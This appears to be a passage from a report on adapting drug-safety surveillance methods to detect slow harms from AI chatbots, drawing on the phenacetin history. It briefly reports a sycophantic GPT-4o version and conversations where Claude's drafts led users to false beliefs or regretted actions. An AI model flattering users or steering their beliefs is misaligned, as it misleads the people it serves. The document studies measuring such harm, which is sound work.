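Analysts can reduce masking by repeating the calculation with different comparison groups. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compares drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another, but methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the pool, so the researchers repeated the analysis against children's reports on all medicines. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, so its large share of the pool had probably not hidden one. A sensible routine for chatbots would be to compare each product with all the others, with the others minus the market leader, and with something that isn't a chatbot.

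### Checking the count every week

Analysts want to detect a harm early, so they keep checking as new cases arrive, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, five evenly spaced tests on accumulating data have about a 14% chance of at least one, and ten have about a 19% chance. Sequential testing requires stronger evidence at each check, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%.

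The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American programme that draws on electronic health records, tests new childhood vaccines in this way every week. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain the method. The analyst first works out how many cases would have occurred anyway among the people exposed so far, given their age, sex and other characteristics. If the observed count is higher, the analyst calculates a log-likelihood ratio:

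(expected − observed) + observed × ln(observed/expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula assumes that cases follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. With 4 cases expected and 10 observed, the result is (4 − 10) + 10 × ln(2.5) ≈ −6 + 9.16 = 3.16, so 10 cases are about 24 times as likely if the true rate is two and a half times normal as if it is normal.

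Whether 3.16 is high enough for an alarm depends on the plan. If the analyst had planned to stop at 4 expected cases, the limit would be 3.245, and 3.16 would fall just short. If the analyst had also ruled out any alarm based on fewer than three cases, the limit would drop to 2.699, and 3.16 would be a signal. The limit is lower because alarms after one or two cases, which would often be false, are no longer possible. Planning to continue to 100 expected cases, with the same three-case minimum, would raise the limit to 3.712, because a longer period allows more false alarms. An eleventh case would bring the result to 4.13, above all three limits.

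Kulldorff and Silva also calculated how soon such a test would detect a harm. If a drug multiplies the risk by 1.5, a test with a three-case minimum that runs to 50 expected cases has an 83% chance of raising an alarm. When the alarm comes, it comes after about 20 expected cases on average. Rofecoxib raised the risk of serious heart disease by roughly that much compared with celecoxib. Merck sold rofecoxib for five years, but at the rate in the Kaiser records, 3.5 cases per 1,000 people per year, 10,000 people taking it would have reached 20 expected cases in about seven months.

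Seven months is optimistic because it assumes the analyst knows the background rate exactly. If the true expected number in the earlier example were 6 instead of 4, the same 10 cases would give a score of only 1.1. For loneliness, nobody has a reliable figure for how many chatbot users would have been lonely anyway. Small errors in the background rate matter more as the counts grow, and with millions of users they would almost guarantee a false alarm.

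The method also counts only cases that occur within a set number of days after a person starts the drug. That suits vaccines, whose side effects usually appear within days or weeks. With phenacetin, a six-week window would have excluded the kidney damage. A ten-year window would have included many of the cases, but the count for any group of new users would not have been complete until ten years after they started.

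Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to apply formal tests to the AI systems they use, first for changes in the data and then for a drop in accuracy. Their proposal leaves out language models, and the tests would detect a decline in the model's performance but not in the doctors' own skills. But if a hospital regularly tested its doctors' unaided work, it could use sequential limits to decide when a drop in their performance was too large to be chance.

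### Timing as a clue

If every chatbot causes the same harm, comparing them may not reveal it, but the timing of the reports might. Time-to-onset analysis measures how long each person had been using the product when the problem began. Analysts often fit a Weibull distribution to these times. Its "shape parameter" describes how risk changes with time since first use. Risk is constant if the shape is 1, rises if it is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. For example, the risk after two years is twice the risk after one year if the shape is 2, and about 30% lower if the shape is 0.5. A cumulative harm like phenacetin's should have a shape above 1.

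That interpretation is unsafe because analysts haven't followed every user. They have only the reported cases, and the late ones may not have happened yet. A product that has been on sale for two years can't have any reports of harm after three years of use, even if thousands of users will later suffer such harm. Statisticians call this right truncation.

*Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) measured the effect of missing late cases on 64 French reports of lymphoma in people who had taken drugs for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis. The estimated average time to onset was 135 weeks without correcting for the missing cases and 193 weeks with the correction, more than a year longer. The shape parameter was about 1.5 either way, which suggests that the risk rose with time.

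The correction depends heavily on the curve the analyst assumes. With two other standard curves, Leroy and colleagues got averages of 567 and 581 weeks, about 11 years. The Weibull curve fitted the reports best, but the reports contained little information about what would happen later.

A few reports can change whether risk appears to rise or fall over time. Pacaci and colleagues had usable dates for 53 of their 131 cases. The shape parameter was 0.65 for all 53, which suggests falling risk. When they left out the four cases that began more than a year after treatment started, it was 1.39, which suggests rising risk. They treat both figures as descriptions of the reports, not estimates of the risk to patients.

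Reports often lack dates. In *Age-stratified adverse-event reporting signals*, a study of seven other cancer drugs, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) could calculate the time to onset for only 41.1% of 38,479 reports. The reports without dates may also differ from the rest, since people find it easier to remember when they started a drug last month than ten years ago. Doctors are also more likely to suspect a drug that the patient has only just started. Both tendencies make harms seem to emerge sooner than they do.

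Routine data cleaning can remove evidence of late harms. Liu and colleagues excluded any interval longer than ten years, and *Spectrum of psychiatric adverse reactions to cyclin‐dependent kinases 4/6 inhibitors* covers only the first year of treatment. These limits may be reasonable for cancer drugs, but the Newcastle kidney patients had usually taken powders for 5 to 15 years, so a one-year limit would have removed nearly all of them. Anyone studying slow harm from AI should keep late reports and check how much the result depends on them.

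### Comparing groups of users

Comparing different users of the same product also avoids the problem of similar products. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts sequential testing to do this, comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If women over 65 make up 5% of a system's users but send 15% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of three.

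One test works like a series of bets. Before each report arrives, the analyst bets part of an imaginary fund that it will come from a particular group. The analyst sets the odds so that the fund should not grow, on average, unless the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. If it isn't, the chance that the fund will ever grow tenfold is at most 10%. The analyst can therefore check for tenfold growth after every report without raising the chance of a false alarm above 10%. To test 29 groups at once with the same overall limit, the analyst keeps a fund for each group and waits until one has grown 290-fold.

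Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, or heart inflammation, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group over-represented more than twofold. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Two other versions of the test took between 34 and 69 reports to flag the young men.

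These analyses detected the signal quickly, but they were done in hindsight, when the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. The researchers also had to estimate some groups' shares of vaccinations, because the government published figures by age and by sex but not by both together.

Their second example is closer to AI. It uses 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage. Under three different assumptions, the researchers simulated which of them would have complained. They then looked among 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, for those in which applicants with healthy finances were refused unusually often. The betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag a group when the threshold for over-representation was a factor of 1.2, and 4,629 to 16,425 when it was 1.8. The groups it flagged first did have a high rate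 of such refusals, at least 1.65 times the average.

A faster version of the test did less well in one simulation, in which people with poor finances complained the most. It correctly found groups that complained more, but those groups had hardly been treated worse. On average, the groups it flagged first had a rate only 1.05 times the overall one.

To infer harm from reports, an analyst has to assume something about how readily different groups report it. Dai and colleagues give an example in which a group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.75. If its members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per real harm as the average user, their true relative risk is at least 1.75 divided by 1.25, or 1.4.

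Investigators could use the same method to look for slow harm by grouping people according to how long they have used a system. If people who have used a chatbot for more than two years make up 20% of its users but send 50% of the reports of dependence, that is worth investigating, even if every other chatbot shows the same pattern. It wouldn't prove that long use causes dependence, because people who become dependent for other reasons may also keep using the chatbot for longer. The comparison would also miss a harm that develops as quickly in new users as in long-term ones.

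### What a database of AI harms would need

All of these methods would first require agreed names for the harms. Drug regulators use MedDRA, a medical vocabulary with five levels, from very specific terms up to broad groups such as disorders of the nervous system. Suppose six people report emotional dependence, and their reports are split evenly in a database among "addiction", "compulsive use" and "attachment". Each term would then have only two cases, below the minimum of three, although the six reports together would meet it.

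Li and Zhao (2020), in *Adverse Event Enrichment Tests Using VAERS*, found that about 40% of the terms in an American vaccine database never appeared with one common flu vaccine, so they tested groups of related terms together. When they compared a live flu vaccine with inactivated ones, two groups of respiratory problems stood out, which is easier to interpret than a long list of separate symptoms. A vocabulary for reporting AI harms would need similar groups, and definitions clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. Otherwise they will often disagree, as the raters of the Human Line Project's accounts did about delusions.

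Reports would also have to identify the product precisely. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted about a week, so a form that recorded only "ChatGPT" would mix reports about that version with reports about the ones before and after it. Few users know which version they are talking to, so the app should attach the version and date automatically. Analysts could then combine versions when the counts were too small, but they couldn't separate reports that had been recorded without a version.

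Finally, analysts would need to know how many people use each system. Disproportionality analysis doesn't require this, but a sequential test needs it to calculate the expected number of cases, and Dai and colleagues' method needs each group's share of the users. To detect slow harms, analysts would also need to know how long people have been using the system. Companies tend to publish the number of weekly users, which doesn't distinguish someone on their first day from someone in their third year.

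## Recording who used what, for how long, and what happened to them

To measure a slow harm, investigators need years of records on each person, and gaps in those records can make the harm look smaller than it is.

Suppose 10,000 people use chatbots heavily and 10,000 use them lightly. Over several years, 3% of the heavy users and 1% of the light users develop some harm, so the relative risk is 3.0. But the investigators have logs from only one company. In those logs, the 40% of heavy users who also use other companies' products look like light users, so their 120 cases are counted in the light-use group.

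| Group | People | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really heavy users | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |
| Really light users | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Heavy according to the logs | 6,000 | 180 | 3.0% |
| Light according to the logs | 14,000 | 220 | 1.6% |

The relative risk falls to about 1.9. Studying more people would not correct this, because the error isn't due to chance. A study ten times as large would still give about 1.9, with a narrower confidence interval that made the wrong answer look more reliable.

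The result can even reverse if investigators rely on self-reports and people who fall ill are more likely to hide their use. Up to 80% of heavy painkiller users in Australia denied heavy use. If 80% of the heavy users who were harmed denied it, but only 40% of the unharmed ones did, the relative risk would come out at 0.4, and heavy use would appear to protect people.

### Packets, urine and pharmacy records

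Researchers have tried three ways of finding out what painkillers people took, the simplest of which is to ask them. *Case-control study on analgesics and nephropathy (SAN)* (Heinemann, Garbe and colleagues, 2005) describes how researchers did this in Germany and Austria to find out whether painkillers without phenacetin also damage the kidneys. Interviewers visited new dialysis patients at home, as well as people of the same age and sex from the same region. They brought a list of brand names and an atlas with pictures of old and new painkiller packets. They asked when each person had started and stopped taking each brand, how much they took and why, and used important events in the person's life to fix the dates. The researchers could then calculate a lifetime dose in grams from the answers.

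The lifetime dose matters because recording only whether someone took a drug can hide most of the risk. Heinemann and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pommer, which found no increased risk of kidney disease in people who had taken less than 100 grams of phenacetin. The odds ratio was about 2 for 100 to 499 grams, 2.6 for 500 to 999 grams, and 9 for a kilogram or more.

Interviews depend on memory and honesty. Dialysis patients have often searched their past for a cause, so they may remember more than healthy people do. To even this out, the researchers sent everyone the same letter in advance, which asked them to think about the chemicals and medicines they had come across in their lives but did not mention painkillers. If someone then described years of headaches but no painkillers, the interviewer asked again.

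Swiss researchers chose whom to follow by testing urine for phenacetin's main breakdown product, because they did not want to rely on people's answers (Dubach, Baumeler and colleagues, 1971, *Project for a study on regular intake of analgesics in women*). In 1967 and 1968, 7,311 women aged 30 to 49, employed at 88 companies, each gave three samples over a few days. Of these women, 1,045 had at least one positive sample. They gave three more samples, and 704 tested positive again. The final group of regular users consisted of 623 women.

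A single urine sample tested negative about half the time, even when the person had taken a dose within the previous 24 hours. If those misses were independent, three samples from a daily user would all test negative one time in eight. The test also couldn't distinguish phenacetin from paracetamol, because phenacetin breaks down into paracetamol. Most importantly, the test could detect only what someone had taken in the past day or so, so the researchers had to keep testing the women every year to track use over a decade.

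The women's employers had offered them a check for kidney disease and diabetes, and nobody told the women that the researchers were also looking for painkillers. An ethics committee probably wouldn't allow that now.

Pharmacy records avoid many of these problems, because the pharmacist notes the drug, the amount and the date when dispensing it. The Kaiser study of rofecoxib used such records from one health organisation, and the FDA's Sentinel system uses them from many organisations.

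### How Sentinel works

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to set up a monitoring system with access to data on 100 million people by July 2012, according to the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016). The insurers and health organisations that take part, known as data partners, keep their own records instead of copying them into one FDA database.

The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that each partner first converts its records into a common format, so that a diagnosis or prescription looks the same everywhere. Suppose the FDA wants to know whether drug A causes more kidney failure than drug B after three years of use. Sentinel's operations centre sends every partner the same program. Each partner runs it on its own computers and sends back totals, such as 12 cases among 4,000 people on drug A and 6 among 4,000 on drug B. If a second partner finds 18 cases among 6,000 people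 on drug A and 9 among 6,000 on drug B, the combined totals are 30 and 15 cases per 10,000, a relative risk of 2. A real analysis would also adjust for age and other differences. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners send information about individuals only when a question requires it, and then without names or other direct identifiers.

Records of who took a drug, for how long, and what happened to them can reveal a slow harm. The FDA used its Sentinel monitoring system to compare patients on hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood pressure drug, with patients on another type of blood pressure drug. Those on hydrochlorothiazide had more non-melanoma skin cancer, and the increase was mainly in white patients who had taken large cumulative doses. The FDA added the finding to the drug's label.

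Sentinel would probably have missed the harm from phenacetin because its patient records are too short. The Newcastle patients had usually taken powders for 5 to 15 years, while the Sentinel Initiative (2025) counts 405 million patients with 1.5 billion person-years of data, an average of about 3.7 years each. Americans often change insurers, and a new insurer may give them a new identifier, so their history starts again. Children stay continuously enrolled for a median of 16.9 months, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Characterizing Pediatric Members in the Sentinel Distributed Database*.

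They had also bought the painkillers without a prescription, so no insurer would have had a record. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) lists 197 safety concerns that the core system could not assess between 2016 and 2021. Too little observation time was a reason in 44 cases, and the lack of a link to another data source was a reason in 52. In eight cases, the system could not identify over-the-counter medicine use, and the centre thinks this problem is unlikely to be solved within the present system.

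### What AI companies can count

AI companies have far better records of use than anyone had for headache powders. They can log the time, length and text of every conversation. But they rarely find out whether a user later became depressed, failed an exam or lost a job. Hospitals, schools and tax offices have records of those outcomes but don't know who used a chatbot.

Regulators therefore can't simply copy Sentinel's method for AI systems. An insurer can count the people who took a drug and then had kidney failure because it holds both the prescriptions and the diagnoses. If a regulator sent the same query to OpenAI and a hospital, neither could count the patients who were also users, because OpenAI has the usage records and the hospital has the diagnoses.

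So far, companies have mostly published figures from their own data. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to study conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries and drops any group that comes from too few accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

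In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could easily afford to do this weekly. But Clio was built to find patterns across conversations, not to follow people over time. The published study also left out business customers, so it would be of little use for studying deskilling at work.

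OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares would be 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, although some belong to more than one group.

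Rates this low are hard to measure. Suppose 0.02% of users actually have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and the detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The system would flag about 0.07% of users, and five out of seven of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A rise from one year to the next could therefore reflect a new definition.

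A weekly rate also can't distinguish a lasting problem from a brief one. If 1.2 million people show signs of emotional attachment every week, they could be the same people all year or a different 1.2 million each week, which would add up to about 62 million. The first case would be much more worrying for each person, while the second would affect many more people. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show whether ChatGPT caused any of these problems.

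Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for subtler problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead someone to believe something false, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe kind was the potential for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

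Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

A language model produced the ratings on a four-level scale from none to severe, and more than 95% were within one level of a human rating. That is a loose standard on such a short scale, because a moderate case rated as severe would still meet it, and that error matters a great deal for a count of severe cases.

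The main limitation for studying slow harm is that Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations. They could not follow a user from one conversation to the next or find out what happened to them a year later. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. To look back over a year, the researchers had to use more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Disempowerment potential rose over that year, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

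People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so a scheme that waits for users to report a problem would miss many of them.

### What is a dose of chatbot?

Hours with a chatbot vary far more in content than tablets of a medicine do. Two people who each send 100 messages a week have the same dose by message count, even if one is fixing a spreadsheet and the other is deciding whether to leave her husband. The large difference between topics in Sharma and colleagues' data suggests that the kind of use matters at least as much as the amount. For deskilling, the most useful measure may be the share of a task that someone does with the system. A doctor who uses AI software in nine colonoscopies out of ten gets little unaided practice, even if those nine take only a few hours.

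The timing of use matters as well as the amount. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks may be a sign of a worsening illness. Heinemann and colleagues made lifetime dose their main measure of painkiller use, but they also planned to look at timing, including how long people had taken painkillers and "peak use", a year of heavy use with little before or after it.

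Nobody yet knows which measure best predicts harm from a chatbot, so it would be sensible to record the data needed to calculate several. For each user and week, a company could keep the number of minutes and messages, the broad topics, the model, and the features used, such as voice or memory, even after deleting the text of the conversations. Researchers should still choose their main measure before they look at the results, to limit false alarms.

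Some use will be missing from any one company's logs, as in the invented example. People may also use AI without realising it, when it is built into a search engine or an email program. An interviewer could show people screenshots of old apps, much as Heinemann and colleagues used pictures of packets, but screenshots wouldn't help people recall AI use they never noticed.

### A new model under an old name

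Phenacetin stayed the same molecule for the roughly ninety years it was on sale, but German companies often changed a painkiller's ingredients while keeping its name. A patient who remembered the brand correctly might therefore not know whether it had contained phenacetin. Heinemann and colleagues solved this with a database of every painkiller that had ever contained phenacetin and the dates when it did.

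AI products change much faster. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The August 2025 version met the company's standards 27% of the time, and the version it described that October met them 92% of the time. OpenAI chose hard cases, so neither figure reflects ordinary use, but it estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% in real use. Someone who remembers using "GPT-5" in the autumn of 2025 could have used either version.

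Even the user's choice of model doesn't reliably show which model replied, because OpenAI now redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models. These are the conversations for which researchers of psychological harm most need accurate records. A company should therefore record which model wrote each reply, not just which one the user selected.

A public database of model versions and their dates, like the one for German painkillers, would help outside researchers. It would help more if it included test results for each version, such as how often the model agrees with users who are wrong. Researchers could then add up the hours a person spent with highly sycophantic models across versions and companies. This would partly solve the problem that nobody uses a single version long enough to suffer a slow harm from it.

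### Linking the records without exposing people

Few people would want chat logs joined to medical records. A prescription may reveal one illness, but years of conversations can reveal affairs, crimes, suicidal thoughts and the secrets of friends who never agreed to take part. Removing names isn't enough to make the logs anonymous, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

Summaries are safer but still carry some privacy risk. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's final output when they checked an analysis of 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee privacy mathematically for descriptions in ordinary language. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information might be extracted from such summaries.

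One option is for a trusted third party to link records of AI use to diagnoses without receiving any conversations. The AI company and the health service would each turn a person's name and date of birth into the same secret code. The company would send the third party the codes with weekly totals of use, and the health service would send the codes with diagnoses. The third party would match the codes and give researchers only tables of counts. Neither the company nor the health service would see the other's data.

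This would protect privacy fairly well, but many people give chatbots a false name or only an email address, and each failed match would leave a gap in the record. The third party would also be an attractive target for hackers. Somebody would need the legal power to require companies to take part. Sentinel operates under the FDA's public health authority, and an AI version would need its own legal basis.

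People could also donate their data. Mitchell and colleagues describe projects in which users donate anonymised copies of their chats, and recommend "dynamic consent", which lets people change their minds during a study. A donor can include conversations from several companies, which would fix the main error in the invented example. But donors are unlikely to be typical, and people who are ashamed of how much they use a chatbot may be the least willing to donate.

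A panel would be slower and more expensive, but it could collect data that nobody records now. Its members would agree in advance to share their usage, take regular tests without AI, and let researchers see their health or school records. Some companies have begun this kind of research. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long trial and analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before.

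Keeping people in a study for long enough is difficult. Dubach and colleagues wanted 450 women in each group after five years. They calculated they would need to start with 582 per group if 5% dropped out every year, and 1,373 if 20% did. The survey of Character.AI users lost 63% of its participants in the first year. If that rate continued for five years, researchers would need to start with more than 60,000 people per group. Dropout usually slows after the first year, so this estimate is too high, but it shows why money may be better spent on keeping members than on recruiting them.

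Researchers running a panel would also have to be honest with its members. Participants in both painkiller studies were not told of the interest in painkillers, partly because people were likely to lie about using them or refuse to take part. Automatic logs make such secrecy less necessary because they don't depend on anyone's answers. But people who know that researchers are tracking their hours with a chatbot may use it less or switch to one that isn't tracked.

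## Testing whether the product caused the harm

Good records of exposure can show who used a product, but not whether the product harmed them. In 1953, Spühler and Zollinger could not tell whether headache pills had damaged their patients' kidneys or whether failing kidneys had caused the headaches that the patients took the pills for. The obvious way to find out was to follow people whose kidneys still worked, some of whom took the pills and some of whom didn't, and compare how many in each group developed kidney disease.

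### Twenty years with Swiss working women

Dubach and colleagues began with a quick survey of ten Swiss watch factories in 1965. About 17% of the women regularly took pills containing phenacetin, and women with traces of the drug in their urine had more kidney and bladder problems than the others. But the researchers examined everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether the pills or the problems came first.

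In the larger study, researchers compared the 623 regular phenacetin users identified by urine tests with 621 women who had no trace of the drug in their urine and said they took painkillers no more than once a week. The two groups matched on age and on whether the women had children, and as far as possible on nationality, marital status and type of work. The researchers examined everyone's blood and urine in 1968 and then followed both groups.

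The researchers needed those first measurements because they suspected that the painkiller users might have had more urinary infections before taking any painkillers. They would have preferred to recruit healthy young people and watch some of them take up painkillers, but they thought this was impossible. So they began with established users, whose kidneys might already have suffered some damage.

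By 1978, 6.7% of the phenacetin users had raised creatinine, compared with 0.9% of the controls. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level is a sign that the kidneys are failing.

The deaths took longer to accumulate. Dubach, Rosner and Sturmer (1991) reported in *An epidemiologic study of abuse of analgesic drugs* that 74 of the phenacetin users had died within 20 years, compared with 27 of the controls.

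| Outcome over 20 years | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| Death from kidney or urinary disease | 16.1 | 3.9 to 66.1 |
| Death from cancer | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.3 |
| Death from heart or circulatory disease | 2.9 | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| Heart attack, heart failure or stroke, fatal or not | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.6 |

Before adjustment, the phenacetin users were 2.7 times as likely to die as the controls. The figure fell to 2.2 once the researchers allowed for year of birth, smoking and length of follow-up, so those differences explained less than half of the gap. The confidence interval for kidney deaths is very wide, probably because hardly any of the controls died that way, but even its lower end is nearly a fourfold risk.

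Reverse causation might account for a few early deaths among women who were already ill in 1968, but it is a poor explanation for a sixteenfold difference over 20 years in women who had been well enough to work. The researchers also tested everyone's urine for salicylates, the group of painkillers that includes aspirin. Women who took those presumably had aches and pains too, but they were no more likely to die. A urine test can't show how much aspirin a woman took over the years, but the comparison still makes it less likely that the ailments behind the painkiller use caused the deaths.

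The study's main drawback was that it was slow. The 20-year results came out in January 1991, after most countries had banned phenacetin. Regulators had acted on autopsies, hospital cases and, at best, the ten-year results. If researchers recruited a similar cohort of chatbot users in 2027, they would not have 20-year results until 2047. They would do better to decide in advance what to publish after one, three and five years, and what result would justify acting early.

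### Phenacetin, aspirin or the mixture?

The Swiss study left open whether regulators should ban only phenacetin or every painkiller sold as a mixture. Manufacturers could easily replace phenacetin with paracetamol, which the body makes from phenacetin. If the mixture was the problem, the new powders would be as dangerous as the old ones.

Animal experiments suggested that the mixture of painkillers caused the harm. In *Experimental renal papillary necrosis* (1978), researchers gave rats moderate doses of painkillers over a long period. Aspirin damaged the kidneys more than phenacetin or paracetamol did, and combining it with either drug caused even more damage. The researchers suggested that aspirin reduced blood flow to the inner kidney. The results were consistent with the Australian patients who had got worse after switching to paracetamol mixtures, but not with the Swiss women, in whom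 salicylates seemed harmless. Rats may also respond differently from people.

American researchers tried case-control studies, which are much quicker than cohorts. For *Analgesic use and chronic renal disease* (1989), Sandler and colleagues telephoned 554 adults in North Carolina with newly diagnosed kidney disease, or their relatives, and 516 people from the same area. Daily phenacetin users had an odds ratio of 5.11 for kidney disease compared with infrequent users (95% interval 1.76 to 14.9). The odds ratio was 3.21 for daily use of paracetamol, also called acetaminophen (1.05 to 9.80), and 1.32 for daily aspirin (0.69 to 2.51). The paracetamol result was alarming because the drug was the usual replacement for phenacetin, but the lower end of the interval was close to 1, which would mean no association.

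In 1994, Perneger and colleagues compared 716 dialysis patients with 361 people whom they found by dialling random telephone numbers. According to *Long Acetaminophen Use Linked to Kidney Damage* (Los Angeles Times, 1994), people who took more than one paracetamol tablet a day had about twice the usual risk of kidney failure. The researchers estimated that the drug caused about 10% of the 50,000 cases of kidney failure in the United States each year. They again found no extra risk from aspirin.

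Johnson & Johnson, which makes the paracetamol brand Tylenol, had an interest in disputing this, but its objection was a good one. Doctors often told patients to switch from aspirin to paracetamol at the first sign of kidney trouble. Those patients would then have a history of paracetamol use when they started dialysis, even if the drug hadn't damaged their kidneys. The switch would also make aspirin look safer than it was.

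### Leaving out the last few years

Investigators can reduce this problem by using lagged exposure, which counts only what people took up to a set time before the illness appeared. Anything taken for its early symptoms is then less likely to count.

Michael Fored and his colleagues tried this in Sweden. They interviewed 926 patients with kidney failure who did not yet need dialysis, and a randomly chosen comparison group. In his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Risk factors for the development of chronic renal failure*, Fored reports that regular use of either paracetamol or aspirin without the other was associated with about two and a half times the risk of kidney failure. The risk also rose with the lifetime dose. Writing for Swedish doctors, Fored added that the links remained essentially unchanged when the researchers ignored the last five or ten years of use.

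That is evidence against reverse causation, but the researchers did not think it ruled reverse causation out. Some kidney diseases progress slowly for more than ten years. It is also a little suspicious that two such different drugs had the same relative risk, especially when both American studies had found no added risk from aspirin. The results would look like this if people in poor health took more painkillers of every kind. Fored and colleagues suggested that the drugs might make an existing kidney disease worse, which is different from causing one.

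For *A long-term prospective controlled study of analgesic abuse in Belgium*, Elseviers and De Broe (1995) visited 200 heavy painkiller users and 200 matched controls at home every year for seven years. Kidney function became abnormally low in 12 of the users and 2 of the controls, a relative risk of 6.1 (1.4 to 25.9). Only 8% of the users were taking phenacetin, according to a summary of the study by Elseviers and De Broe, and all 12 affected users took mixtures of at least two painkillers with caffeine or codeine.

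This is the best evidence against the mixtures, but it has a serious weakness. The participants were aged 21 to 86, and half were over 53, so many had been adults while phenacetin was widely available. Someone who took only paracetamol mixtures in 1990 could still have had kidney scarring from phenacetin taken in 1970.

### A review, a new study and who paid for it

By then kidney specialists had come to blame the mixtures. In a 1996 position paper, the US National Kidney Foundation endorsed a definition of analgesic nephropathy that covered any long-term, habitual use of at least two such painkillers together, usually with codeine or caffeine. The German-speaking kidney societies issued their own statement that year.

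The drug regulators of Germany, Austria and Switzerland responded by asking a panel of scientists, whom they chose jointly with the pharmaceutical industry, to review the evidence. In 2000, Feinstein, Heinemann and colleagues concluded in *Relationship between nonphenacetin combined analgesics and nephropathy* that there was too little evidence to link the mixtures without phenacetin to kidney disease, and called for new studies.

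One of the panel's criticisms was that doctors usually diagnosed analgesic nephropathy partly because they knew the patient took a lot of painkillers, and seldom had specific evidence from kidney tissue. If a history of painkiller use is part of the diagnosis, nearly everyone with the diagnosis will have used painkillers, whatever damaged their kidneys. Psychiatrists would create the same problem if they diagnosed "chatbot psychosis" only in people who used chatbots. Investigators can avoid this by having someone diagnose the illness without knowing what the patient used.

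Nanra, who had led the research in Newcastle, replied in a letter to the journal that the panel was ignoring good evidence. In animal experiments, mixtures without phenacetin had damaged the kidneys of 38% to 75% of the animals, compared with 17% to 70% for mixtures containing it. He also wrote that people in Australia who had abused mixtures without phenacetin for more than eight years had continuing kidney disease.

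The new study was *Analgesics use and ESRD in younger age* (van der Woude, Heinemann and colleagues, 2007), the German and Austrian one in which interviewers carried an atlas of painkiller packets. It compared 907 new dialysis patients with 3,622 other people. Everyone was under 50 and, as far as the interviewers could establish, had never taken phenacetin. The researchers did not count painkiller use in the five years before dialysis. The highest third of users had an odds ratio for needing dialysis of 1.02 compared with people who took few or no painkillers, with a narrow confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.28.

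The study is reassuring for people who take a tablet now and then, but much less so for heavy users, because its highest third began at a lifetime dose of just 217 grams, or about 430 ordinary 500-milligram tablets. Someone taking 12 Australian headache powders a day would have swallowed that much painkiller in about three weeks.

Only 30 people, 19 patients and 11 controls, had taken more than 3 kilograms. Among them, the odds ratio was 6.02 (2.83 to 12.81). Van der Woude and colleagues thought that other illnesses explained the result, because the patients in this group had far more conditions related to kidney failure than the controls did. But the list of conditions included high blood pressure, which 85% of all the dialysis patients had, and kidney disease itself, which 97% had. Patients with kidney failure will always score higher on such a list, whatever caused the failure. The researchers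 acknowledged that their study could neither confirm nor refute their explanation.

They also found an odds ratio of 0.75 for people who had taken less than 217 grams. Painkillers are unlikely to protect the kidneys, so some bias probably made them look safer than they are. Perhaps doctors had told people with early kidney disease to avoid them, or perhaps the healthier users were more willing to be interviewed. If the bias affected the highest third equally, their true odds ratio would be about 1.4 (1.02 divided by 0.75).

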